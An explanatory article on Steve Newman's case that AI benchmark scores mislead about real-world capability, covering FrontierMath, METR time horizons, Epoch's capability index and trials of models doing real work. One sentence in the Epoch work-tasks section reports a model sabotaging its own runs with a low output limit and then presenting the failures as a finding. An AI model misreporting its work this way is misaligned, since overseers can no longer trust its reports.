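# Steve Newman on why benchmarks mislead as measures of AI progress

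## Exams that AI passed before it could do the job

Steve Newman is a software engineer who writes about AI. He co-founded Writely, the online word processor that Google bought and turned into Google Docs, and later started Scalyr, which made software for searching server logs. He writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, which was called Am I Stronger Yet? when he published *Are we on the brink of AGI?* there in January 2025. Since 2023 he has argued in the newsletter that scores on standard AI tests are a poor guide to what AI can do in real work, because people build tests around what is easy to measure.

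Researchers call such a test a benchmark. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, and they use it to compare AI models. Usually a program counts the right answers, or runs the model's code against prepared checks, and reports a percentage. A benchmark becomes saturated when models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model's score partly reflects memory.

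### Chess and the bar exam

Newman's earliest argument applies even to an uncontaminated test. His *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) opens with a cycle that has run since the early days of computing. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, because nobody can see a mechanical way to pass it. Someone else writes a program that passes. People can see how the program works, so they decide the test never required intelligence and propose another. Newman mostly blames the tests for this cycle. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, cited in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, attributes it to human pride, saying that people dismiss a skill as merely mechanical once a machine has it.

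Newman argues that people swap the question they care about for one that is easier to grade. He calls the substitute a proxy test and says proxies keep turning out to be easier for AI than the original question.

Early computer scientists wanted to know whether a machine could reason. That is hard to grade, so they turned to chess, which has a clear winner and seemed to require reasoning to play well. But a program can play chess very well without being able to reason in general. It searches through possible moves and replies, scores each position it reaches by rules of thumb, and picks the move that leads to the best score.

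Newman's more recent example is the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023, with what Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) calls a top score. Newman wrote that GPT-4 passed by drawing on a massive library of training material, but lacked the memory, reliable reasoning over a long stretch, and habit of sticking to known facts that a practising lawyer needs.

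An exam that predicts how well people will do a job may not predict how well a language model will do it. Newman explains why most fully in *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, the earlier version of the post, which he published on LessWrong. Proxy tests have constrained domains, such as a chessboard, and limited context, such as a bar exam booklet that contains everything the candidate needs to know about a case. A language model can therefore take in the whole question and produce the whole answer in one go, without having to find out what the client's problem is or remember what somebody told it months earlier. People who pass the exam can generally do the job because they already have those other abilities, which examiners never had to check. The same constraints make grading inexpensive and objective, so test writers have good reason to keep them.

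Newman also points to self-driving cars. He wrote that progress on artificial problems had often beaten expectations, while progress on driving, a real task, had consistently fallen short. That was a fair description in 2023, but it relies on a small sample picked after the fact. It is also consistent with a milder interpretation, that AI passes the exam first and becomes able to do the job some years later. In that case, passing the exam was an early sign of progress that people mistook for the ability to do the job.

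### Every test has its own scale

Newman returned to the subject in April 2025, at the start of *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, his commentary on a study by the evaluation group METR. He shows a chart with one line per benchmark. Nearly every line climbs fast, but each measures something different. Someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. When models master a test, researchers bring in a harder one whose percentages are not comparable with the old ones, so the scores cannot be joined into a long trend line. He also argued that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of the AIs of 2027 or 2035, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

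Newman also uses reading comprehension as an example of a proxy that failed. By 2018 language models had passed the human score on one reading comprehension benchmark but were, in his words, "still useless for most tasks".

Of the hard tests that AI has recently saturated, FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, fell the fastest. A reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026), recounts its history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, and the best models solved under 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thought the hardest problems might remain beyond AI for several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Professors and postdocs wrote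 most of them, each condensing some weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote beside its sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised, June 2026 |
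| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | revised, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | revised, June 2026 |

The second and third rows come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the rest come from henry. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its launch.

While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than anyone had expected. Epoch AI had two AI models flag suspect problems and mathematicians check them, then released a revised version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors; Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. If every one of those errors made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have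 scored 62% on the first version. The repairs probably explain part of the jump from 38% to 83%, but they cannot account for the climb from 5% to 97.6%. Epoch normally excludes two of the 43 problems because they are public, so a score of 97.6% would correspond to 40 right answers out of 41.

Tier 4 also allows the kind of shortcut that worried Newman. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none if not, regardless of its reasoning. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

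FrontierMath supports Newman's point about saturation but gives much less support to his point about proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems by the time of its release, so real achievement in mathematics came along with the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a successor test that almost entirely replaces the proxy with real research problems. It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. For each one, a model must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check, within a budget of $300. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Within a month, then, one model scored 97.6% and 3% on two mathematics benchmarks from the same group, which clearly illustrates Newman's complaint about scales. Yet unsolved problems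 also weaken his point that tests for future models do not exist, because mathematics, at least, already has a stock of questions beyond today's models.

Whether a benchmark has saturated can depend on who runs it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small, unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% in the test makers' own standard setup, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

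### Leaked answers

Contamination is a minor part of Newman's argument. He mentions it briefly in the 2023 post as a practical obstacle to building a standard set of long software tasks, because solutions may leak into later training data once someone publishes the set. In the LessWrong version, he raises a similar worry about using old requests for software fixes as a test. When he mentioned GPT-4's library of training material, he meant that the model had absorbed a great deal of text, not that it had seen the exam questions.

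Researchers have since measured how much leaked answers raise scores, with mixed results. FrontierMath allows an unusually clean check because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. If leaks were raising the scores of OpenAI's models, those models should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. On the three easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems on these tiers whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI holds back 20 problems along with their solutions, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 48 problems in the Tier 4 comparison, the check could easily miss a modest effect, but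 it counts against leakage as the main cause of the rise in scores.

Other benchmarks have fared worse. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score on ExploitBench, a computer security test, fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may come from harder items, so it is an upper limit on the effect of memorisation. *Section 6*, a summary of the capability results that Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model's results on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, held up after Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorised. It also reports that Anthropic dropped the image-and-text test MMMU-Pro because it could not resolve doubts about contamination. For the Erdős problems, Epoch's remedy is to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest.

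### One scale for many tests

The lack of a long trend line was a fair complaint about individual benchmarks, and researchers have found ways round it. METR's time horizon, which grades tasks by how long they take people, is one. Another came in December 2025 from a team at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, rate models and benchmarks together, much as chess sites give ratings to both players and puzzles. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

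score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ traces an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a steep slope means that scores rise sharply over a small gain in capability. The team put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary hard benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 4, it predicts under 2% and 50%. The raw percentages don't show that the gap in capability is the same in both cases.

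The team took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and adjusted every C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Most models had never taken most of the tests, so the method relies on overlap. If one model took an old test and a middling one, and a newer model took the middling test and a hard one, all three tests can go on one scale. This scale provides the long trend line Newman said was missing. On it, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

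The method also produced evidence against Newman's stronger claim that "Performance on one benchmark doesn't say much about performance on another." A single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. A separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that two factors explain most of the variance across benchmarks. One is general ability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

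These figures probably make the method look a little better than it is. They describe scores that the team had already used in the fitting, and newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks rise together. Newman's example also dates from 2013, when speech recognisers were separate programs built for a single job, so there was little reason to expect their progress to predict anything about reading. His claim is too strong for today's general-purpose models, which still differ from skill to skill, but only modestly. Epoch AI now maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 41 benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

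The combined score is still a flawed proxy, because it misses any ability that all 38 tests miss. Ho and colleagues concede that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically valuable work, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human experts to the scale to make the scores more intuitive, a reader on LessWrong replied that the average human, the skilled generalist and the domain expert were all still employable.

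## Planning a child's summer, and other work that tests leave out

No combination of tests can measure an ability that none of them covers. Newman tried to name some of those abilities in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a post from early 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Newman complained that people kept forecasting its arrival without listing what people do. He thought the tests "only measure things that are easy to measure", not that they were wrong.

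He also expected models to improve fastest at those things. Developers train a model partly by having it attempt practice tasks and adjusting it after each success or failure, so they need tasks that a computer can grade quickly. Such tasks also make convenient benchmarks. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, Newman wrote that each attempt teaches the model roughly one bit of information, namely whether it succeeded. Those bits accumulate quickly when an attempt takes seconds, but a project lasting a month yields only one bit a month. Developers can reduce this problem by running many attempts at once or by grading the steps along the way, though grading the steps again requires a way to measure how well the work was done.

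### Camps, carers and hundreds of constraints

Newman's best example, which came from Kathy Pham, is planning a child's summer activities for a parent. The planner has to find out what the child likes, which camps have places, and when friends, relatives and other carers are free. Much of this isn't written down, so the planner must work out whom to ask, how to ask, and when to chase a reply. The planner can safely assume some things but must check others. Answers arrive over days and out of order, and the planner has to keep track of every conversation.

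The plan must also satisfy constraints, which Newman puts in the hundreds, such as where each camp is, when it starts and ends, what ages it takes, and when the family is on holiday. It should favour what the family cares about most, and it should contain no mistakes. Suppose a planner gets each constraint right 99% of the time, the plan has 200 constraints, and the planner's errors are independent. The chance that the whole plan is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a planner that gets each constraint right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 82%. The first planner would score 99% on a test that gave marks for each constraint, even though most of its plans would contain a mistake.

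Someone could turn planning a child's summer into a benchmark by giving the model a table of camps and a list of rules. But that would remove the work of finding out what belongs in the table and leave the kind of scheduling puzzle that ordinary software has long handled well.

Newman gives similar examples of other work that tests leave out. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 of profit. The AI would have to pick a good idea, know when to abandon it, hire people, and avoid being cheated by anyone who realised they were dealing with an AI. A support specialist at a business software company has to learn the product's common faults on the job, keep up as new ones appear, and know when to ask a colleague for help without wasting the colleague's time.

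From these cases Newman drew six capabilities that he thought the models of early 2025 lacked:

- Managing complexity: keeping a large project's details and constraints in view while planning it and while doing each part, and ignoring whatever doesn't matter to the part in hand.
- Metacognition and dynamic planning: knowing what one doesn't know, noticing when work has stalled, and changing the plan when circumstances change.
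- Learning and memory: picking up a new job or a person's preferences from little experience, and using that knowledge later as readily as if it had been in the training data.
- Leveraging external information: finding what matters in a mass of email, internal documents or web pages, and judging which sources to trust.
- Judgement: setting priorities, dividing up resources, pushing back in a negotiation, and reconciling people who want different things.
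- Creativity and insight: producing new ideas, good explanatory metaphors and stories that aren't trite.

The list came out of a dinner conversation among guests who included a senior employee of a leading AI lab, an economist, the founder of a company that builds AI agents, and someone from an organisation that makes benchmarks. They disagreed about how fundamental the gaps were. Perhaps a model could produce a good insight if asked for twenty and then asked to choose the best. They mostly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to fall and would need significant changes in how models are built. By August, Newman was less sure of the labels. He wrote that all of them were debatable, since ChatGPT already had a form of memory, and that he knew something was missing but didn't know what it was.

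### Jagged abilities

A person who can solve doctoral-level physics problems can usually tell a hard question from an easy one. Newman noted that GPT-5 had to decide how long to think about each question and, according to many users, often misjudged it. This is an example of jagged abilities, in which a model excels at some tasks that people find hard and fails at others that they find easy.

ARC-AGI puzzles were Newman's clearest case. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which people can often do in minutes. By August 2025 some models scored well on the original set, but they still struggled with the harder ARC-AGI-2 and with ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. Newman took this as evidence against the common view that a model can learn a new idea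 from a few examples in its prompt. He suggested that the examples may only help it retrieve ideas from its training. He conceded that models may also struggle simply because they have little practice with pixelated pictures.

He linked this to how much practice models need in general. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. A reader replied that the teenager has had about fifteen years of preparation, since a newborn could not be taught to drive. That is a fair objection to the number, but fifteen years of childhood still include far less driving than Waymo's logs.

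The puzzles have quickly become outdated. Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3 Deep Think model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own setup and 62.7% in the standard one. The AI software company MindStudio describes OpenAI's setup as an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, which the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not have. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes, said Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

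If the adapter accounts for most of the 37-point difference, then performance depended heavily on what the model could remember, and the dinner guests were right about the weakness. They were less clearly right that fixing it would take a new kind of model. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) included another test of the same weakness, a complex board game that models can try to get better at with experience. The first results suggested that AI still learned poorly from experience, but they predate Astra by two months.

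### The Riemann hypothesis and the weekend in Boston

Newman's post opens with a joke by the AI researcher Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston.

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has real part ½. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Written out, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

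Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and several separate programs checked the proof itself. Few people had expected this so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

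Newman's theory explains the result rather well, because the problem was extraordinarily hard to solve but a solution in Lean is among the easiest things to grade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, drew a similar lesson with more alarm. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at building AI.

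Newman's list of missing capabilities holds up less well. In the comments under *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a mathematician had objected to the assumption that such a proof would not need them. The commenter wrote that a person who settled a major conjecture would have to manage complexity, monitor their own thinking, exercise judgement, learn and remember, and have new ideas, which are five of the six capabilities on Newman's list. Unlike an exam question, a research problem isn't written by someone with a solution in mind. The commenter allowed that AI might succeed by brute force, as it did in chess, but doubted it because mathematics has a deep structure that chess lacks.

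The proof mostly supports the commenter's view. One of Newman's examples of managing complexity was writing code that fits into a large existing codebase, and the proof does this on a huge scale, with 17 million lines that compile against Mathlib. Claude also showed signs of metacognition. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

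The conclusion needs two qualifications. Alpöge is an expert and worked on the proof with Claude, so the proof isn't evidence of what a model can do alone. Newman had also worried in August 2025 that models solved hard mathematics "the wrong way", through obscure theorems or long calculation, when much of the value of a proof lies in what people learn from it. Williams writes that this proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

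Newman's list still holds in a narrower form. Models can now show judgement and manage complexity where they get prompt feedback that a step is wrong, as they do from Lean. A summer plan gets no such check until a child arrives at a full camp.

The second half of the joke is harder to settle. OpenAI advertises Astra as able to fill in online forms and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. An assistant that fails more than a quarter of the time is not yet reliable, but the test covers general computer tasks and may not show how well Astra plans trips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Anthropic's strongest public model would not be appreciably better than a cheaper one for "a thousand household uses". That could mean that models already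 do household tasks well, or that the latest gains don't improve performance on them. Four days after the proof, Williams still thought it possible that AI could solve the toughest mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding.

### Running a shop

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a real trial of the business example, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and took requests competently, but it lost money, let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. A few months earlier, Newman had listed being easy to cheat among the likely failures.

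That model is now several generations old. Mowshowitz recounts that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other tests, and called the model "jagged AGI". One enthusiast's trial of a new model is much weaker evidence than a month of accounts, and Suleyman's $1,000,000 is still a far higher bar than either.

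### Epoch's staff grade the applicants

Epoch AI, which maintains the combined benchmark index, has also tested models on its own employees' work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed every task. Epoch then ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded each result against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

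In the October round the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why that does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the results if an employee had submitted them. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but made a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

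*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, in which again none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The two models it names roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

| Model | Epoch's benchmark index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
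| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

The 174 figure comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about eight points on the index but did not improve on the work. This is the best direct evidence for Newman's claim, because the same organisation measured both. But the sample is small and comes from one unusual employer, and a handful of tasks could account for much of a 17-point gap.

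The mistakes fit Newman's list. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may not be reliable graders. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time and Epoch has partly automated it. The test also shows that what Newman calls "easy to measure" depends on time, since people can grade this sort of work if they are willing to spend the hours.

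### Code that passes and code worth keeping

Critics of benchmarks, including Newman, had often pointed out that test questions are more neatly packaged than real work. In Second Thoughts in August 2025, he added that benchmarks also simplify the outputs. A grader marks an answer right or wrong and discards it, but at work people have to keep using what was produced. Code can produce the right result and still be needlessly long, repeat a function that exists elsewhere in the program, or add complications that slow down whoever changes it next. The damage isn't apparent in any single task, but over months it builds up into a bloated program full of conflicting styles. Newman allowed that a tireless AI might instead keep a codebase tidier than any person would.

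METR compared the two standards directly in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by giving 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to be merged into the projects without changes. Even the code that passed lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written, and METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix it.

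*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) later reported a larger comparison. Maintainers of projects used in the coding benchmark SWE-bench reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed its tests, and would have rejected about half. METR accounted for maintainers also rejecting some human code. However, the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after a review.

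Evidence from a working company is more favourable to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against a flood of broken code, but weaker evidence about the slow decay that Newman had in mind, because developers revert a change when it breaks something, and seldom because it is long-winded or repeats what another file already does.

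## What METR's graph of task lengths does and does not show

In 2023 Newman suggested grading AI by how many hours of programming work it could do. METR built a measure of this kind in March 2025 and used it to graph six years of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the graph on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

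### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), so METR combined three sets of tasks, about 170 in all. The first has 66 single steps of software work that each take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, has longer, self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has machine learning research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

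METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. For each task, it took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR had no reliable times, it mostly used experts' estimates.

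The models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve for each model that predicts success from task length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' formula, so the predicted success rate is 50% when t equals H. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. With β at 0.6, its predicted success rate is 80% on a ten-minute task and 12% on an eight-hour one.

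GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds and GPT-4's was about five minutes. Going from two seconds to 50 minutes takes about 10.5 doublings, or one every seven months over six years. METR extended this trend to project that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

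### Newman's 40-month correction

In April 2025 Newman called METR's method perhaps the first rigorous way to forecast how fast AI would improve at real tasks. He also thought many readers had mistaken the graph for confirmation that AI could replace most workers within five years.

METR's tasks come from software and related fields, with some simple reasoning and arithmetic, and language models are unusually good at these. Newman pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often do a 50-minute programming task but almost none of the much shorter ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. METR's later work supports him. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, wrote on METR's website in January 2026 that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Newman also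 suspected that AI might improve more slowly in its weaker fields, just as wind turbines have got cheaper more slowly than solar panels. METR has so far found similar exponential trends in the other fields it measured, which is evidence against this.

The tasks are also tidy. METR scored their messiness on a scale that runs up to 16, with higher scores for tasks that have unclear goals, missing context, other people involved or no automatic way to grade them. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks, and Transformer notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR found broadly similar trends at different levels of messiness, but those trends are little help in predicting performance on work messier than anything in the set.

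The people METR timed had a handicap too. They were good programmers, but they had never seen the code before. METR checked how much this mattered by giving contractors jobs that its own staff had already done as part of their normal work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An employee who knew the code might therefore do one of Claude's 50-minute tasks in 3 to 10 minutes.

A tool that succeeds at half its tasks leaves people to find out which ones it failed and do those themselves. At an 80% success rate, time horizons were about five times shorter than at 50%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was ten minutes.

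Newman took 10 as a middle value for the context correction and 5 for reliability, and multiplied them to get 50. Models need about 5.6 doublings to make up a 50-fold difference, which takes about 40 months at seven months per doubling. He thought messy tasks and work outside software might add years more, so he put AI at full human level across a broad range of tasks at least ten years away.

The factor of ten is probably too high for long tasks. A contractor who spends a month in a codebase gets to know it, so the gap between contractor and employee should narrow. The delay also depends on the pace of progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models close a 50-fold gap in about 20 months.

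Newman had planned to end by saying that AGI almost certainly could not arrive within five years, but he held back after METR estimated that OpenAI's new o3 model had a horizon of about an hour and a half, well above the trend. He quoted Kwa's guess that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which developers can use for training, but would keep doubling every seven months on more realistic tasks. If the faster pace continued, Newman wrote, models could have a 50% chance of completing month-long software tasks by 2027.

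### From Writely to Scalyr

In late 2025 Newman challenged the idea that an AI able to do a month's work would soon be able to do a project of any size. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in Second Thoughts, compares two projects from his career.

In 2005 Newman, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter built the first version of Writely in four months, which is about one person-year of work. Some of it was hard, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it at once. But they could easily keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up without worrying about the long-term consequences of their decisions.

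Scalyr took about 100 person-years over a decade, and Newman lists skills that Writely had never required:

- Preventing whole categories of faults. The software ran on thousands of servers, so engineers couldn't keep up by fixing problems one at a time. They had to look over a month of incidents, spot a pattern, and find one safe change that would deal with all of them.
- Changing strategy. After its largest customer left, the company spent months working out that its real advantage was processing huge volumes of data quickly and cheaply. It then spent years building on that, in steps small enough for the team to handle, while testing its riskiest assumptions early.
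- Diagnosing subtle slowdowns. A minor change to the code could ruin the system's speed. Recording everything would have produced too much data to manage, so engineers had to judge which few points to watch.

Newman wrote that he could not have done this in 2005 and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way.

Newman was answering a draft forecast, which argued that an AI able to plan, break down tasks and correct its mistakes would move quickly to longer projects by reusing the same skills. In August 2025 he had already asked why longer tasks should be harder, since a robot that can assemble 10 bookshelves can assemble 20. METR doesn't count such repetition as added length, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For tasks that don't split up so easily, Second Thoughts suggests that longer ones involve higher-level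 decisions, such as whether to spend two weeks on prototypes before starting. Newman saw no reason to expect each doubling in task length to be easier than the last.

A later reanalysis gives him some support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises by roughly the same amount each time the task length doubles. It therefore rises much more from 30 minutes to five hours than from 3 minutes to 30. The curve shows no sign of doublings getting easier on longer tasks, though METR's tasks are far shorter than a year-long project.

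Newman took a project of Scalyr's size, 100 person-years, as the threshold for fully automating software engineering. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200,000 hours. The best models then had a horizon of about two hours, which left about 16 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that threshold around the beginning of 2035, though he thought going from a 50% success rate to full competence could take until the late 2030s. There were hints in METR's recent data of a four-month doubling time, which would move the 2035 date to the early 2030s. He warned that these estimates all relied on a single graph from a single study.

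A reader who does research on language models replied that AI research should be easier to automate than software engineering. The reader's average project lasted three or four months, major ones rarely took more than nine, and even the biggest were easy to divide into parts. The reader thought that by 2028 AI would be able to do a project that now takes two or three researchers three to six months. That is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work, or about a hundredth of the work that went into Scalyr.

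### The trend since then

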